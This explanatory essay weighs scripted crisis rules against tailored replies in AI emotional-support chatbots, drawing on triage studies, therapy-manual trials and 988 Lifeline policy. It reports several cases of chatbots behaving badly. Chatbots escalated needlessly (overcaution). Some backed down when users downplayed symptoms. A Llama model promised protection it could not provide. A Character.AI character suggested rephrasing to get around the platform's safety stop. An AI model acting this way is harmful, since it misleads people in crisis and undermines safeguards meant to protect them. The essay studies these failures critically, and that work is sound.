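# Individualized versus guideline-driven responses in AI emotional support conversations

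## Rules, tailoring and escalation in emotional support

People who are anxious, grieving or thinking about suicide often write to an AI chatbot, sometimes before or instead of telling anyone else. The chatbot uses a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text and composes a new reply to each message. The company that offers the chatbot has to choose how much of the reply to decide in advance. It can write a rule, such as giving a crisis line number whenever someone mentions suicide, or it can let the model work out what each person needs.

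Suppose someone writes at five in the morning: "Still awake. Honestly everyone would have an easier week without me around. Can you help me word an email to my boss saying I'm not coming in?" The message doesn't show whether the writer is exhausted and wants a day off or is thinking about suicide.

A chatbot that follows a rule might answer, "I'm sorry you're feeling this way. If you are having thoughts of suicide, you can call or text 988 at any time." (988 is the US Suicide and Crisis Lifeline.) A chatbot that tailors its reply to the writer might offer to draft the email and then ask, "When you say they'd have an easier week without you, do you mean you need a break from everybody, or are you having thoughts of ending your life?"

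If the writer is in danger, the rule provides a phone number within seconds and requires no insight from the model. If the writer is only worn out, the same reply ignores the email and may feel dismissive. The tailored question could distinguish the two situations, provided the model detects that there is something to ask about and the writer answers honestly. But a writer who closes the app instead of answering won't have received a number.

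A *guideline-driven response* follows a rule, script or protocol that sets its content or timing in advance. An *individualized*, or tailored, *response* fits what the person has said, what they want and what they can act on. *Escalation* is any step that moves a person from the chatbot toward human help, such as naming a helpline or alerting emergency services. An *escalation rule* pairs a trigger with a required action. For example, a rule might require the chatbot to show a crisis line when a user states suicidal intent.

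### Missed and needless escalation

A chatbot can get escalation wrong in two ways. In a *missed escalation*, it doesn't escalate when the person is in danger. In a *needless escalation*, it escalates when the person is not in danger, or escalating leaves the person worse off.

Laura Reiley, a journalist whose daughter died by suicide in 2025, describes a missed escalation in *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter's ChatGPT Log*, an interview by Stephanie Hepburn, editor of the crisis-care publication CrisisTalk. Her daughter told ChatGPT about her suicidal intentions but hid them from her human therapist. Reiley argues that a therapist who heard them would have had a duty to act. She also acknowledges that many people confide in chatbots because no relative will find out and they won't be hospitalized against their will. Requiring chatbots to report more users could therefore lead fewer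 people to confide in them. Milder steps can also do harm. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test for chatbots that serve family caregivers, counts a referral to the 988 crisis line as an error when the user is only venting, because it erodes trust.

Chatbots in early 2026 strongly tended to escalate needlessly, at least when they had all the details of a case. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 112 psychiatric cases at four levels of urgency, had a psychiatrist check them, and gave each case to 15 chatbots as one long message. The chatbots underestimated the urgency of 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%). In all 23, they advised an assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of an immediate one, so these people would still have been referred, but late. Of the 786 wrong answers in the study,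 763 were too urgent. When a case called for an assessment within a week, the chatbots recommended something faster 80% of the time.

Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to overrate more of the other cases. This is partly a trade-off, because the chatbots ranked the cases in much the same order and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between levels. But when Weilnhammer and colleagues shifted those lines for each chatbot, accuracy rose and the chatbots missed no additional emergencies. At least on these cases, some of the extra caution had been unnecessary. The right answer is also not always clear, as two clinicians who rated the same case agreed only 63% of the time.

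The typical message in that study had more than 500 words and contained every fact a clinician would want, while the five-in-the-morning message has fewer than thirty words. In the simulated conversations of *TherapyProbe* (2026), chatbots recognized direct statements of suicidal intent but missed indirect ones. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reported a similar result from the Seattle company Mpathic. The six major models Mpathic tested mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when risk was subtle or built up over a long conversation.

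### The parts of a reply

A reply to a distressed person involves several decisions, and a company can set rules for some of them and leave the rest to judgment.

| Decision | Fixed in advance | Left free |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to ask about suicide | Ask whenever the trigger appears | Ask when the message leaves it open |
| Whether to name a helpline | Always | When this person might use one |
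| Which helpline | Look it up by country | Choose by what the person has said, such as text over phone |
| When | In the very next reply | After hearing more, or again if danger grows |
| In what words | Approved text | The model's own |
| Whether to keep talking | Always stop, or always continue | Decide case by case |

The helpline number is the best candidate for a fixed rule, since it has a right answer and improvising adds nothing. In *What Do AI Chatbots Have to Say for Themselves?*, an episode from early 2026, Hepburn put the same veiled and explicit messages to four chatbots. ChatGPT's voice mode named no helpline for either. When she asked why, it gave the lifeline's old ten-digit number, which still works but is much harder to remember than the 988 that a lookup table would have returned.

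It is harder to write good rules for timing and wording. One respondent in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who had turned to chatbots in a crisis, grew frustrated at being told repeatedly to call a helpline, and never called. "Always give the helpline" could mean showing the number once and then continuing the conversation, or showing it every time, and the two would have led to quite different conversations. *DistressBench* (2026), a test written by clinicians and crisis counselors, scores replies on seven dimensions for a similar reason: a model can connect someone to help and still fail to calm them.

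Mixed replies are common. In Hepburn's test, Claude and Gemini mentioned 988 in response to both kinds of message and kept the conversation open. The reply to the five-in-the-morning message could likewise include a fixed line with the number, a direct question, and the email.

### Where a rule can sit

A company can also choose not to write a rule. Alex Cardinell, the founder of the companion app Nomi, said in 2024 that if a user spoke of self-harm, the companion should stay in character and work out for itself what would help. In *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People*, Hepburn pairs this view with a complaint from the Harvard psychiatrist John Torous that most leading chatbots simply told people in crisis to go somewhere else. Companies that do want a rule can put it in several places, and the choice affects how reliably the rule works.

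OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes training models to follow written standards, which include directing people to crisis lines. Training changes what a model tends to write but doesn't guarantee any particular sentence. For example, ChatGPT's voice mode gave Hepburn no crisis line number, but its text mode named 988 when she typed the same messages. OpenAI told her that both modes ran on the same model, GPT-4o (which it has since replaced), and that the same question could still produce different answers.

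The operator, the business that deploys a model, can give it instructions that apply to every conversation. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra et al., 2026) tested three health chatbots on WhatsApp, using another language model to play the users. The chatbots recognized emergencies but backed down when the user played down the symptoms. The Kenyan chatbot initially kept advising urgent care in only 2 of 9 such scenarios. Stricter instructions helped but were not enough, because the software around the model had its own list of triggers, which no longer matched the instructions. After the team fixed both, the chatbot kept advising urgent care in every such scenario. Most of these emergencies were physical, but a chatbot faces the same pressure when a suicidal person writes "forget it, I'm just tired."

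A classifier is a small model that scans messages and flags those that match a category, such as suicide risk. The flag can bring up a banner or button whatever the main model writes. Anthropic's Claude has a banner of this sort. Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth researchers, adds human contact. According to Hepburn's *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*, a flag sets off a flashing button that connects the user to 988, a text line or 911, and a member of the care team calls or texts. Everyone who is flagged gets the same offer of help, while the chatbot keeps replying in its own words. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the project, says the classifier sometimes flags people who are talking about death with no intention of acting.

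OpenAI also moves sensitive conversations from some of its models to others that it considers safer. This rule determines which model answers but doesn't prescribe the wording of the answer.

The strictest example comes from Character.AI, a platform where users talk to invented characters. In late 2024, after a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old user, the company announced a pop-up with a crisis line. In *After Teen's Suicide, Character.AI Is Still Hosting Dozens of Suicide-Themed Chatbots*, Dupré saw the pop-up three times in 16 test conversations, in response to only two exact phrasings, and could ignore it and keep chatting. By June 2025 the company had replaced it with a system that halted the chat when certain words appeared and showed a "help is available" button. The user could continue only by avoiding those words.

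Stopping the chat prevents the model from writing anything harmful, and harmful replies were what the lawsuit was about. But the trigger is unreliable. Hepburn tried a message about feeling overwhelmed and not wanting to be here, which had set off Therabot's emergency module, and it set off nothing on Character.AI. When she asked about the safeguard, a character on the platform suggested rephrasing to get around it. In her later test, "suicide" and "eating disorders" stopped the chat while "depression" and "self-harm" did not, and it took several clicks to reach any help. A keyword stop would let the five-in-the-morning message through and might block a student writing an essay on prevention. It also gives people in danger a reason to avoid the words that would reveal it. Jacobson has a more basic objection. He would rather people kept using something they are already willing to use, and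 fears that cutting them off could do serious harm.

Character.AI later imposed a broader restriction. Axios' *OpenAI and Character.AI tighten safety after chatbot-linked suicides* (2025) reported that the company would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by November 25, 2025. In response, the California Department of Public Health publicized other sources of support because some young people might find the loss unsettling. Usage limits can also cut off conversations unintentionally. In early 2025, Hepburn sent Claude a test message about being suicidal and received a notice that she had reached her message limit.

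Handing a conversation directly to a human helper can go wrong in several ways, even though it sounds like the safest option. In the Kenyan chatbot, the step that asked a clinician to review a case also ended the session. When one simulated user then disclosed hearing voices that urged her to harm her baby, her message went to the main menu. Mittal and colleagues fixed this with a queue that holds the conversation until a person takes it. *Relic and Gumi* (2026), a study of a companion agent, adds that a protocol needs defined triggers, wording and staffing, and a fallback reply for when the handoff fails.

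*Protective Capacity Hallucination* (2026) documents chatbots that promised protection they had no ability to provide. In the study's first phase, a Llama model did so in every session and never referred anyone to a hotline. A rule against such promises does not seem to limit how well a reply can be tailored.

### How many people this concerns

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit *or implicit* signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The five-in-the-morning message could count toward the second figure but not the first.

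OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users. If the share has not changed, 0.15% of that is 1.8 million people a week. Both the share and the user count are uncertain. OpenAI warned that its estimate of the share might change materially as its methods improved, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that OpenAI's own earlier research counted accounts and browser cookies, so one person could appear more than once. The percentage is also based on what people wrote, so it does not measure how many were in danger, went on to attempt suicide, or hid what they felt. Converting the weekly share into a yearly one would require knowing how many people return.

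Low percentages also make detection harder. The *base rate* is the share of all cases in which the thing being looked for is present, and when it is tiny, even a good classifier can raise mostly false alarms. If 1,500 of a million users show explicit signs, a hypothetical classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would produce 1,425 correct flags and 9,985 wrong ones, so about seven in eight flags would be wrong. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of everyone else, about 59% of its flags would be correct.

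The harm from wrongly flagging a user depends on what the flag triggers. A banner takes a moment to read. A hard stop ends a conversation the user wanted, and an alert to the emergency services could send police to the home of someone who needed help with an email.

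## Treatment manuals compared with therapists' discretion

Long before chatbots, psychotherapists argued about how much of a treatment to fix in advance, and some tested the question in randomized trials. A *treatment manual* is a written protocol that tells a therapist what to do, in what order and for how long. Coping Cat, a manual for treating anxious children, takes 16 to 20 sessions. The child learns to notice unrealistic fearful thoughts and to relax, then gradually faces what they fear and practices at home. A therapist without a manual might use all of these techniques, but would decide for each child which to use and when.

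### Why researchers wrote manuals

Manuals began as research tools, as Truijens, Zühlke-van Hulzen and Vanheule explain in their 2018 evidence review, *To manualize, or not to manualize*. A trial compares people who receive a therapy with otherwise similar people who don't. Any difference in how the two groups fare can be attributed to the therapy only if everyone in the first group received the same one. If fifty therapists each improvised, a good result would show that something helped but not what, and nobody could repeat the treatment.

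*New Methods of Treatment Efficacy Research* (1997), a paper on trials of addiction treatment, lists further uses for manuals. They give supervisors a standard for training and judging therapists, help clinics adopt promising treatments, and introduce clinicians to approaches other than their own. Even *Follow Your Patient, Not A Manual* (2022), an opinion piece in Psychiatric Times, credits manuals with the evidence that justifies paying for psychotherapy.

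By 2015 the American Psychological Association recognized more than 350 therapies that came with manuals. In the UK, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advised in 2009 that the relevant manual should guide a treatment's structure and length. Truijens and colleagues object to carrying manuals over from research into clinics. Trials need manuals, so evidence accumulates for therapies delivered with them. This evidence shows that the therapies work, but not that they work better with a manual than without one.

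Clinicians had more practical complaints. Garfield argued in 1996 that a standardized approach might make it impossible to tailor treatment to each client. In the late 1990s, Addis and colleagues added that a manual usually covers one disorder while clients often have several, and that no clinician can master a manual for every diagnosis.

Another concern is that trials measure average results across a group, so a manual that helps the average patient may suit some patients badly. In *Improving treatment outcomes for adolescents with borderline personality disorder*, Bo, Sharp and colleagues (2022) warn against a "diagnostic Procrustean bed," meaning that patients are forced to fit a diagnosis. They prefer to start from the psychologist Gordon Paul's question of which treatment, by whom, works best for this individual with that problem and in which circumstances.

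Defenders of manuals reply that a good therapist can individualize a treatment while staying within its manual, which Kendall and colleagues call "flexibility within fidelity." Kazdin and Wilson add that treatments for one disorder often relieve others. In *What clinicians think of manualized psychotherapy interventions*, a review by Forbat and colleagues, clinicians who had used manuals rated them well and thought they left room for flexibility. This gives the defenders some support, although clinicians who dislike manuals are presumably less likely to have used one.

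Some manuals contain very little script. Taylor's manual for the *Tavistock Adult Depression Study*, a trial of psychoanalytic therapy, is "permissive rather than prescriptive." It sets out principles and lets trained therapists follow the patient's story wherever it leads. It still has a separate section on problems to expect, including suicidal crises.

### Therapy with and without a manual

Truijens and colleagues searched for studies comparing a therapy delivered from a manual with the same kind of therapy delivered without one. They had found six by March 2016.

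| Problem treated | Therapy without a manual | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Phobias | Cognitive behavioral therapy, planned by the therapist for each client | Manual did better |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Similar to the phobia study | No difference |
| Sexual offending | Group therapy | No difference in aggression or attitudes |
| Addiction | Cognitive behavioral therapy at the therapist's discretion | No difference |
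| Bulimia | Cognitive behavioral therapy, replanned as it went along | Both worked, but fewer patients failed to respond or relapsed without the manual |
| Irritable bowel syndrome | Hypnosis tailored to the patient | Tailored hypnosis did better |

(Cognitive behavioral therapy, or CBT, works on unhelpful thoughts and habits.) Six studies of six different problems provide little evidence for a general conclusion, and a study that found no difference may have been too small to detect one. Truijens and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody should promote manuals as superior, but the table doesn't show that discretion is superior either. Two of the three reviewers work in a department of psychoanalysis, a tradition that generally doesn't favor manuals. They were aware of the risk of bias and had the third, a social psychologist, run the main searches.

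The manual in the phobia study required exposure, in which patients confront what they fear, and exposure is exceptionally effective for phobias. Therapists without the manual who chose exposure did just as well, so Truijens and colleagues credit the technique rather than the manual. They are right that exposure produced the benefit, but a patient whose therapist skipped it would have been better off with a therapist who had the manual. The reviewers also point out that many therapists are reluctant to use exposure, and a rule can be worth having when people tend to avoid a step that works.

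Treatments without a manual can also vary widely. In *Improvement of personality functioning in patients with personality disorders* (2026), they ranged from psychodynamic groups to art therapy and physical exercise.

A later German trial tested whether a manual helps in ordinary practice. In *Transfer of manualized Short Term Psychodynamic Psychotherapy (STPP) for social anxiety disorder*, Wiltink, Ruckes and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 49 psychodynamic therapists either to learn a manual in two workshops of about five hours each or to carry on as usual. Psychodynamic therapy explores a patient's emotional conflicts and patterns in relationships. After 25 sessions, 9% of patients in the manual group and 16% in the other group were in remission. The difference was not statistically significant, so chance could easily explain it. The estimate was also so imprecise that the results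 are compatible with anything from the manual cutting the odds of remission by four-fifths to nearly tripling them.

Patients in the manual group started with more severe anxiety. The researchers had randomized the therapists but let patients choose among them. In an earlier trial of the same manual, 26% of patients reached remission, but those therapists had first treated practice cases and had much more supervision. Ten hours of workshops may have been too little to change what experienced therapists do.

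### Tailoring from prewritten parts

Internet therapy is closer to a chatbot than office therapy is, because much of the treatment is text. Johansson, Sjöberg and colleagues (2012), in *Tailored vs. Standardized Internet-Based Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Depression and Comorbid Symptoms*, randomly assigned 121 Swedish adults with major depression to one of three groups for ten weeks. The standardized group worked through eight fixed chapters of CBT. In the tailored group, the researchers used a diagnostic interview and questionnaires to choose up to ten of 25 chapters for each person, so someone who also had panic attacks could get chapters on panic. Therapists answered both groups by email. The third group joined a moderated online discussion about depression.

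By the end, 44% of the tailored group had recovered, compared with 30% of the standardized group and 10% of the discussion group. Both treatments reduced depression more than the discussion did, but did not differ significantly from each other. The trial was too small to rule out a useful difference between them. It could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.69 standard deviations or more, and the tailored group finished 0.23 ahead on the main depression scale (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary).

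Johansson and colleagues then split the participants by how depressed they had been at the start. In the more severe half, 9 of 18 people recovered with tailored chapters and 3 of 17 with standardized ones. In the milder half, the figures were 7 of 18 and 8 of 20. Six months later, the number of recovered people in the more severe half had fallen to 6 with tailored chapters and 2 with standardized ones. The difference was no longer significant, though symptom scores still favored tailoring.

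A plausible explanation for this pattern is that the more severely depressed people had more additional problems, 2.3 on average compared with 1.4, so there was more for the extra chapters to address. A standard depression program contains nothing on chronic worry, for instance. But only 35 people in the severe half received either treatment, and a few more or fewer recoveries would have changed the result. The tailored group also received more treatment, with more chapters and about 21 more minutes of a therapist's time per person.

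*What therapists do during guidance in individually tailored internet-based cognitive behavioral therapy* (Aminoff, Bielinski and colleagues, 2025) summarizes newer research on tailoring as showing moderate to large improvements, but not necessarily any advantage over untailored programs.

In the Swedish trial, the team chose chapters for each participant but did not tailor the chapters themselves. Software can make such selections by rule, for example by adding a sleep chapter when an insomnia score passes a cutoff. Mukhiya, Wake and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Elements in Internet-Delivered Psychological Treatment Systems*, reviewed 31 studies of internet treatments that adapt to the user and found that rules were the most common method. The studies did not report how much the adaptation contributed to the results. A chatbot company could similarly choose among approved passages based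 on what a user has said, which would individualize the selection while keeping the wording guideline-driven.

### Modular treatment

The strongest single result for flexible treatment comes from the Modular Approach to Therapy for Children, or MATCH. It divides the techniques from three manuals, for anxiety, depression and disruptive conduct, into modules that a therapist can use separately. A flowchart gives a default order and options for handling obstacles. If a child doesn't want to practice facing a fear, the therapist can add modules on praise and rewards. If a depressed child's disruptive behavior interferes with treatment, the therapist can switch to modules that help the parents manage it, then return to treating the depression.

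In *Testing Standard and Modular Designs for Psychotherapy* (2012), Weisz, Chorpita and colleagues randomly assigned 84 clinicians in Massachusetts and Hawaii to use either MATCH, the three original manuals, or their usual methods. They followed 174 children aged 7 to 13, who had an average of 2.7 diagnoses. Weekly ratings by parents and children showed that problems decreased faster with MATCH than with the original manuals (by 0.71 standard deviations) or usual care (by 0.59). The original manuals did not significantly outperform usual care.

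The comparison between MATCH and the standard manuals is especially useful because both groups of clinicians had the same basic techniques, six days of training and weekly consultations. The main difference was that MATCH clinicians were free to rearrange the techniques. Half of the MATCH cases drew on more than one problem area, compared with 2% of the standard cases. MATCH looked less impressive when measured by diagnoses, as children finished with an average of 1.2 after MATCH and 1.5 after the standard manuals, which was not a significant difference. Three of the researchers disclosed that they might earn income from a later version of the manual.

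*The modular approach to therapy for youths* (Hukkelberg, Torsheim and colleagues, 2024) reviews later research on MATCH. *Long-Term Outcomes for the Child STEPs Randomized Effectiveness Trial* (Chorpita, Weisz and colleagues), a follow-up of the original trial, still found better outcomes with MATCH than with usual care two years after treatment. A second trial also favored MATCH. But a further US trial with 156 young people did not reproduce the advantage, and neither did a New Zealand trial with 206, reported in *Effect of Clinician Training in the Modular Approach to Therapy for Children* (Merry, Hopkins and colleagues, 2020).

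Hukkelberg and colleagues' own trial, with 121 young people in Norway, found no evidence that MATCH beat usual care. On one standard checklist, emotional problems fell by 0.50 standard deviations with MATCH and 0.84 with usual care, while parents' ratings of their children's main problems favored MATCH. Neither difference was statistically significant. The team recruited fewer families than planned, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

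Differences between the comparison groups may explain much of the disagreement. In the 2012 trial, only 8% of the content of usual-care sessions matched any of the manuals. In Norway, 54% of usual-care session time matched MATCH techniques, and in New Zealand the figure was 57%. The Norwegian researchers had adapted the coding scheme, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. A flowchart adds less when clinicians already use most of the effective techniques. A fair test of a rule therefore has to report what people do without it.

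### Alerts and preferences

Therapists can also use a rule to detect a problem and then choose the remedy themselves. In *routine outcome monitoring*, patients regularly fill in a questionnaire, and software alerts the therapist when someone is not improving as expected. Boswell, Constantino and colleagues (2024), in *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training*, find the evidence for this feedback convincing, especially for patients who are off track.

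Bo and colleagues are more cautious. In a meta-analysis of 24 studies in adults, therapy with monitoring had better results in almost two-thirds of cases. A review of studies in children was inconclusive, and one trial reported adverse effects in patients with certain personality disorders.

Matching treatment to patients' preferences may affect whether they start it more than how well it works. Psychotherapy Bulletin describes a study of patients who preferred either therapy or medication. Everyone who was offered their preferred treatment began it, compared with 74% of those offered the other one, but the match was unrelated to outcome. In a crisis referral, most of the task is getting the person to contact the helpline, since it can't help them otherwise.

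### Rigid adherence and flexible use

Therapists who follow a treatment manual closely mostly don't get better results, though they should if the manual contains the active ingredients of the therapy. Truijens and colleagues cite a 2010 meta-analysis of 32 studies that found no association between adherence and outcome. Of 15 later studies, five found that closer adherence went with better outcomes and six found no relation. The other four had mixed results or included only selected patients.

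Boswell and colleagues also warn that rigid adherence can do harm. In the classic study, published in 1996, Castonguay and colleagues examined cognitive therapy for depression. Patients did worse when therapists focused more on how distorted thoughts were causing their symptoms, a central part of the method. Judging from the session records, some therapists appeared to have responded to strains in the relationship by pushing the method harder. For example, a patient might say that the exercises felt pointless, and the therapist would treat that as another distorted thought to correct.

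*Differential between-therapist effects in more versus less standardized therapies for depression* (Mehta, Constantino and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Katz and colleagues in which patients improved more when their therapist used techniques more flexibly. The therapists sometimes borrowed techniques that a strict reading of the manual would forbid.

These studies do not establish that rigidity harms patients or that flexibility helps them, because therapists were not randomly assigned to be rigid or flexible, and patients also affect how therapists behave. A therapist worried about a patient who is getting worse may return to the manual, so rigidity could accompany bad outcomes without causing them. A cooperative patient who is recovering anyway makes the plan easy to follow and may also leave time for something extra, so either adherence or flexibility could look helpful.

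Skilled judgment can also make an effective treatment look ineffective. Suppose one patient needs ten sessions of exposure and another needs two, and a good therapist gives each the right amount, so both recover. The amount of exposure doesn't correlate with outcome, even though neither patient would have recovered without it. Similarly, a furnace controlled by a thermostat burns far more fuel in January than in October while the house stays at the same temperature, so someone looking only at fuel and indoor temperature might conclude that the furnace does nothing.

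In an example from text-based support, Aminoff and colleagues coded 1,055 messages that six therapists sent to 62 people in tailored internet therapy. People whose therapists more often praised what they had done improved more (a correlation of 0.33), and people who received more messages with an unsupportive tone reported more negative effects (0.35). Praise may well help, but people who are recovering probably also complete more exercises, which gives their therapists more to praise. Logs of chatbot conversations will contain many correlations that are similarly hard to interpret.

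Boswell and colleagues propose a compromise between manuals and discretion, summarized as "if this/then try that." Therapists learn to recognize certain moments and to leave the plan when one arises. For example, if a patient withdraws or becomes confrontational, the therapist sets the exercise aside, invites the patient to talk about what has gone wrong between them and accepts part of the responsibility. Therapists choose their own wording, though the trigger is fairly fixed. Boswell and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on which response suits which moment. In one meta-analysis, training therapists to repair such ruptures in the relationship had no significant effect on patients overall, though it was associated with better outcomes in CBT-type therapies than in psychodynamic ones.

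### The spread between therapists

Therapists differ in how well their patients do. In one study that Mehta and colleagues cite, 77% of patients recovered with above-average therapists and 46% with below-average ones. A manual might change the size of this gap without changing the average outcome, so comparing only averages could miss the effect.

Mehta and colleagues looked for this in data from a Dutch trial that had randomly assigned adults with major depression to 16 sessions of either CBT, with a highly structured plan for every session, or a psychodynamic therapy that applied principles flexibly. Both therapies had manuals, so the trial compared a strict manual with a more flexible one. On average, the two therapies worked about equally well.

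The analysis covered 254 patients and 59 therapists, each of whom delivered only one of the therapies. For each therapy, Mehta and colleagues estimated the share of the variation in patients' outcomes that lay between therapists. If every therapist's patients did equally well on average, the share would be zero. The researchers adjusted for patients' initial symptom severity and whether patients also took medication.

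| Outcome | Share between therapists, flexible therapy | Share between therapists, structured therapy | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, rated by a clinician | 16% | 2% | Yes |
| Depression, rated by the patient | 16% | 6% | No |
| General distress, rated by the patient | 10% | 4% | No |

In the first row, the variances correspond to a standard deviation between therapists of about 3 points in the flexible therapy and 1 point in the structured one, on a scale where patients had started at about 23.5. If patients improved by 10 points on average in both therapies, and therapists' own averages followed a bell curve, a standard deviation of 3 would mean that about one therapist in twenty averaged less than 5 points of improvement and another one in twenty averaged more than 15. With a standard deviation of 1, almost no therapists would fall in either group.

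Mehta and colleagues suggest that structure may improve weaker therapists' results by giving them a convincing treatment to offer, but worsen the results of therapists who do very well when left free. A health service might then have to choose between consistently decent results and a mixture of excellent and poor ones. This is plausible, but nobody observed the same therapist both with and without structure, so the data can't show directly who would have improved or got worse.

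The narrower spread has other possible explanations. Psychodynamic therapy relies more on the relationship between therapist and patient, which may give individual therapists more influence however strict the manual is. All 24 CBT therapists were psychologists, while 23 of the 35 psychodynamic therapists were psychiatrists or training to be. Therapists also saw only about four patients each, and a reliable estimate would need about 100 therapists with ten patients each. Weisz and colleagues found almost no differences between clinicians in the MATCH trial, even though a third worked without a manual. But with about two children per clinician, they would have struggled to detect any.

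### No diagnosis, no course of treatment and no therapist

None of this research tested what to do when someone may be about to attempt suicide. The trials that Mehta, Johansson, Wiltink, Aminoff, Hukkelberg and their colleagues drew on all had some form of exclusion for people at high risk of suicide or self-harm. Their results can inform the design of ordinary supportive conversations, but not a company's decisions about when to escalate.

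Tailoring in these trials also began with a lot of information. Johansson and colleagues chose chapters after a diagnostic interview, and MATCH clinicians started with standardized assessments and the family's own ranking of its problems. A chatbot may have only the message a user sent at five in the morning. It has to ask something before it can tailor much, and a company could reasonably script that first question and leave the rest to the model.

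A therapist can also correct mistakes over a course of treatment. MATCH clinicians received weekly reports on how each child was doing and could change the treatment if a module wasn't working. A person who writes to a chatbot may never return, and the company may never learn what happened. A fixed minimum is therefore more valuable in a chatbot's first reply than in the first of 16 therapy sessions.

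The result on variation between therapists needs the most adapting, because for a chatbot the variation is among its own replies to the same message. Using approved text for a helpline number would improve the worst replies without making the best ones worse. Using it for the whole reply would remove the worst replies along with the best ones, including the reply that helps with the email and asks the right question.

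Standardization can spread harm further in software than in a clinic, because a chatbot will apply a poor rule to everyone who triggers it until the company changes it. A therapist can set aside a poor manual when a patient is getting worse, and one bad therapist harms only their own patients. But a company can also randomly assign different versions of a low-risk rule across thousands of conversations, a scale therapy researchers could never reach with manuals. That would avoid the problem with correlations, as long as the company also finds out how people fared after they closed the app.

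## How human crisis services judge danger

Crisis helplines have to decide what to do when someone may be about to attempt suicide, a decision that the trials of therapy manuals left out. Like chatbots, their counselors usually have no medical record, often see only typed text, and may never hear from the person again. In the United States the main service is the 988 Lifeline, a network of more than 200 independent crisis centers that people can call, text or message online. It has received 23.3 million contacts since July 2022, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026).

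### From the first question to a safety plan

988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counselors to ask about suicide in every conversation, even if the person only wants to talk about a divorce. Counselors must find out whether the person has thought about suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. The accompanying guide, 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, recommends asking within about five minutes, or five to seven messages in a text conversation. Counselors can use their own words as long as they get the same information.

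Many people don't mention suicidal thoughts unless asked. Nightline Association's *Suicide calls*, a guide for volunteer listeners, cites a study by Ramchand and colleagues in which helpline callers were over 5.6 times more likely to disclose suicidal thoughts when asked than to bring them up unprompted. Counselors may ask more often when they already suspect a caller is suicidal, so asking may not explain the whole difference. But asking takes little effort, and according to the guide, callers rarely react badly.

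If the caller has had suicidal thoughts, the counselor explores the caller's desire to die, intent to act on it, capability to do so, and "buffers," the supports in the caller's life. Some points within these areas are compulsory and others come up only when relevant. The counselor is supposed to cover them while hearing the caller's story, and then to work out a *safety plan* with the caller. This is a short written list of the person's own warning signs, ways of coping, distractions, people and professionals to contact, and steps to make their surroundings safer. The plan's headings are the same for everyone, but the entries have to come from the caller, because advice to phone a sister, for example, is bad for someone who has just fallen out with her.

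In 2018, Stanley and colleagues published some of the best evidence for safety plans. They studied 1,640 suicidal patients at nine emergency departments for US veterans. Over six months, 3.0% of patients who made a safety plan and received follow-up calls showed suicidal behavior, compared with 5.3% of those who received usual care. The researchers did not randomize the patients, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the plan from that of the calls.

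Counselors' manner may also affect how callers fare. In a 2007 study of 1,431 monitored calls to US crisis centers, Mishara and colleagues found that callers tended to be in a better state by the end when the counselor showed empathy and respect and worked through the problem with them. Active listening, in which the counselor mainly reflects back what the caller has said, had no such association. These correlations have the same weakness as those from therapy sessions, because a caller who is already calming down is easier to solve problems with. Still, they are some reason to doubt that a chatbot that only paraphrases a user's distress helps much.

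### When the danger is immediate

988 considers a person to be at *imminent risk* if the counselor believes they are likely to seriously harm or kill themselves very soon unless someone acts. Suicidal thoughts alone don't meet this definition. Even when a caller is at imminent risk, the counselor first tries to involve them in keeping themselves safe and looks for the least invasive step that would work. For example, a relative might come over, or the center might send a mobile crisis team of mental health workers. The counselor sends emergency services without consent only if these efforts fail or a suicide attempt is already under way.

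Counselors can consult a supervisor at any hour. A supervisor reviews every emergency dispatch afterwards, ideally within 72 hours, to check whether the counselor sought consent and tried every alternative first. These reviews let the network find needless escalations, which a company would miss if it investigated only the cases where it failed to escalate.

*What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024), a paper from the nonprofit that administers the network, analyzed nearly two million calls to a group of centers between October 2019 and September 2023. The centers sent emergency services on 2.0% of the calls. Counselors classed about 66,000 calls as involving imminent risk. About a quarter of these led to a dispatch with the caller's agreement, and another quarter to one without it. In another 8%, responders couldn't find the person. The remaining calls, roughly four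 in ten, ended without a dispatch. Drapeau warns that these figures are approximate because centers record such calls differently.

Critics suspect that dispatches are more common than this. *The Problem With 988* (Leigh, Latty and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 survey in which 21 states reported sending police on an average of 3.6% of crisis calls, with a high of 17.3%. That survey also covered crisis lines outside the 988 network, so it doesn't refute the lower figure. The evidence that rates vary between centers is stronger. In data from 2007, one center sent emergency services on 0.5% of its calls and another on 8.5%. Their callers may have differed, but a person's chance of getting a visit probably also depended on who answered.

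The duty to intervene came about because counselors had missed emergencies. Mishara and colleagues monitored calls in 2003 and 2004 and heard 33 in which a suicide attempt was in progress. Emergency services went to only six of these callers. Eight callers changed their minds, and in ten cases the counselor started no rescue. According to Drapeau, this led the network to write its guidelines for callers at imminent risk. When Gould and colleagues studied eight centers in 2012, emergency services went out in 77% of attempts in progress. The studies covered different centers, so the guidelines may not explain all of the change, but counselors relying on their own judgment had clearly failed some callers in the most danger.

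### Rescue without consent

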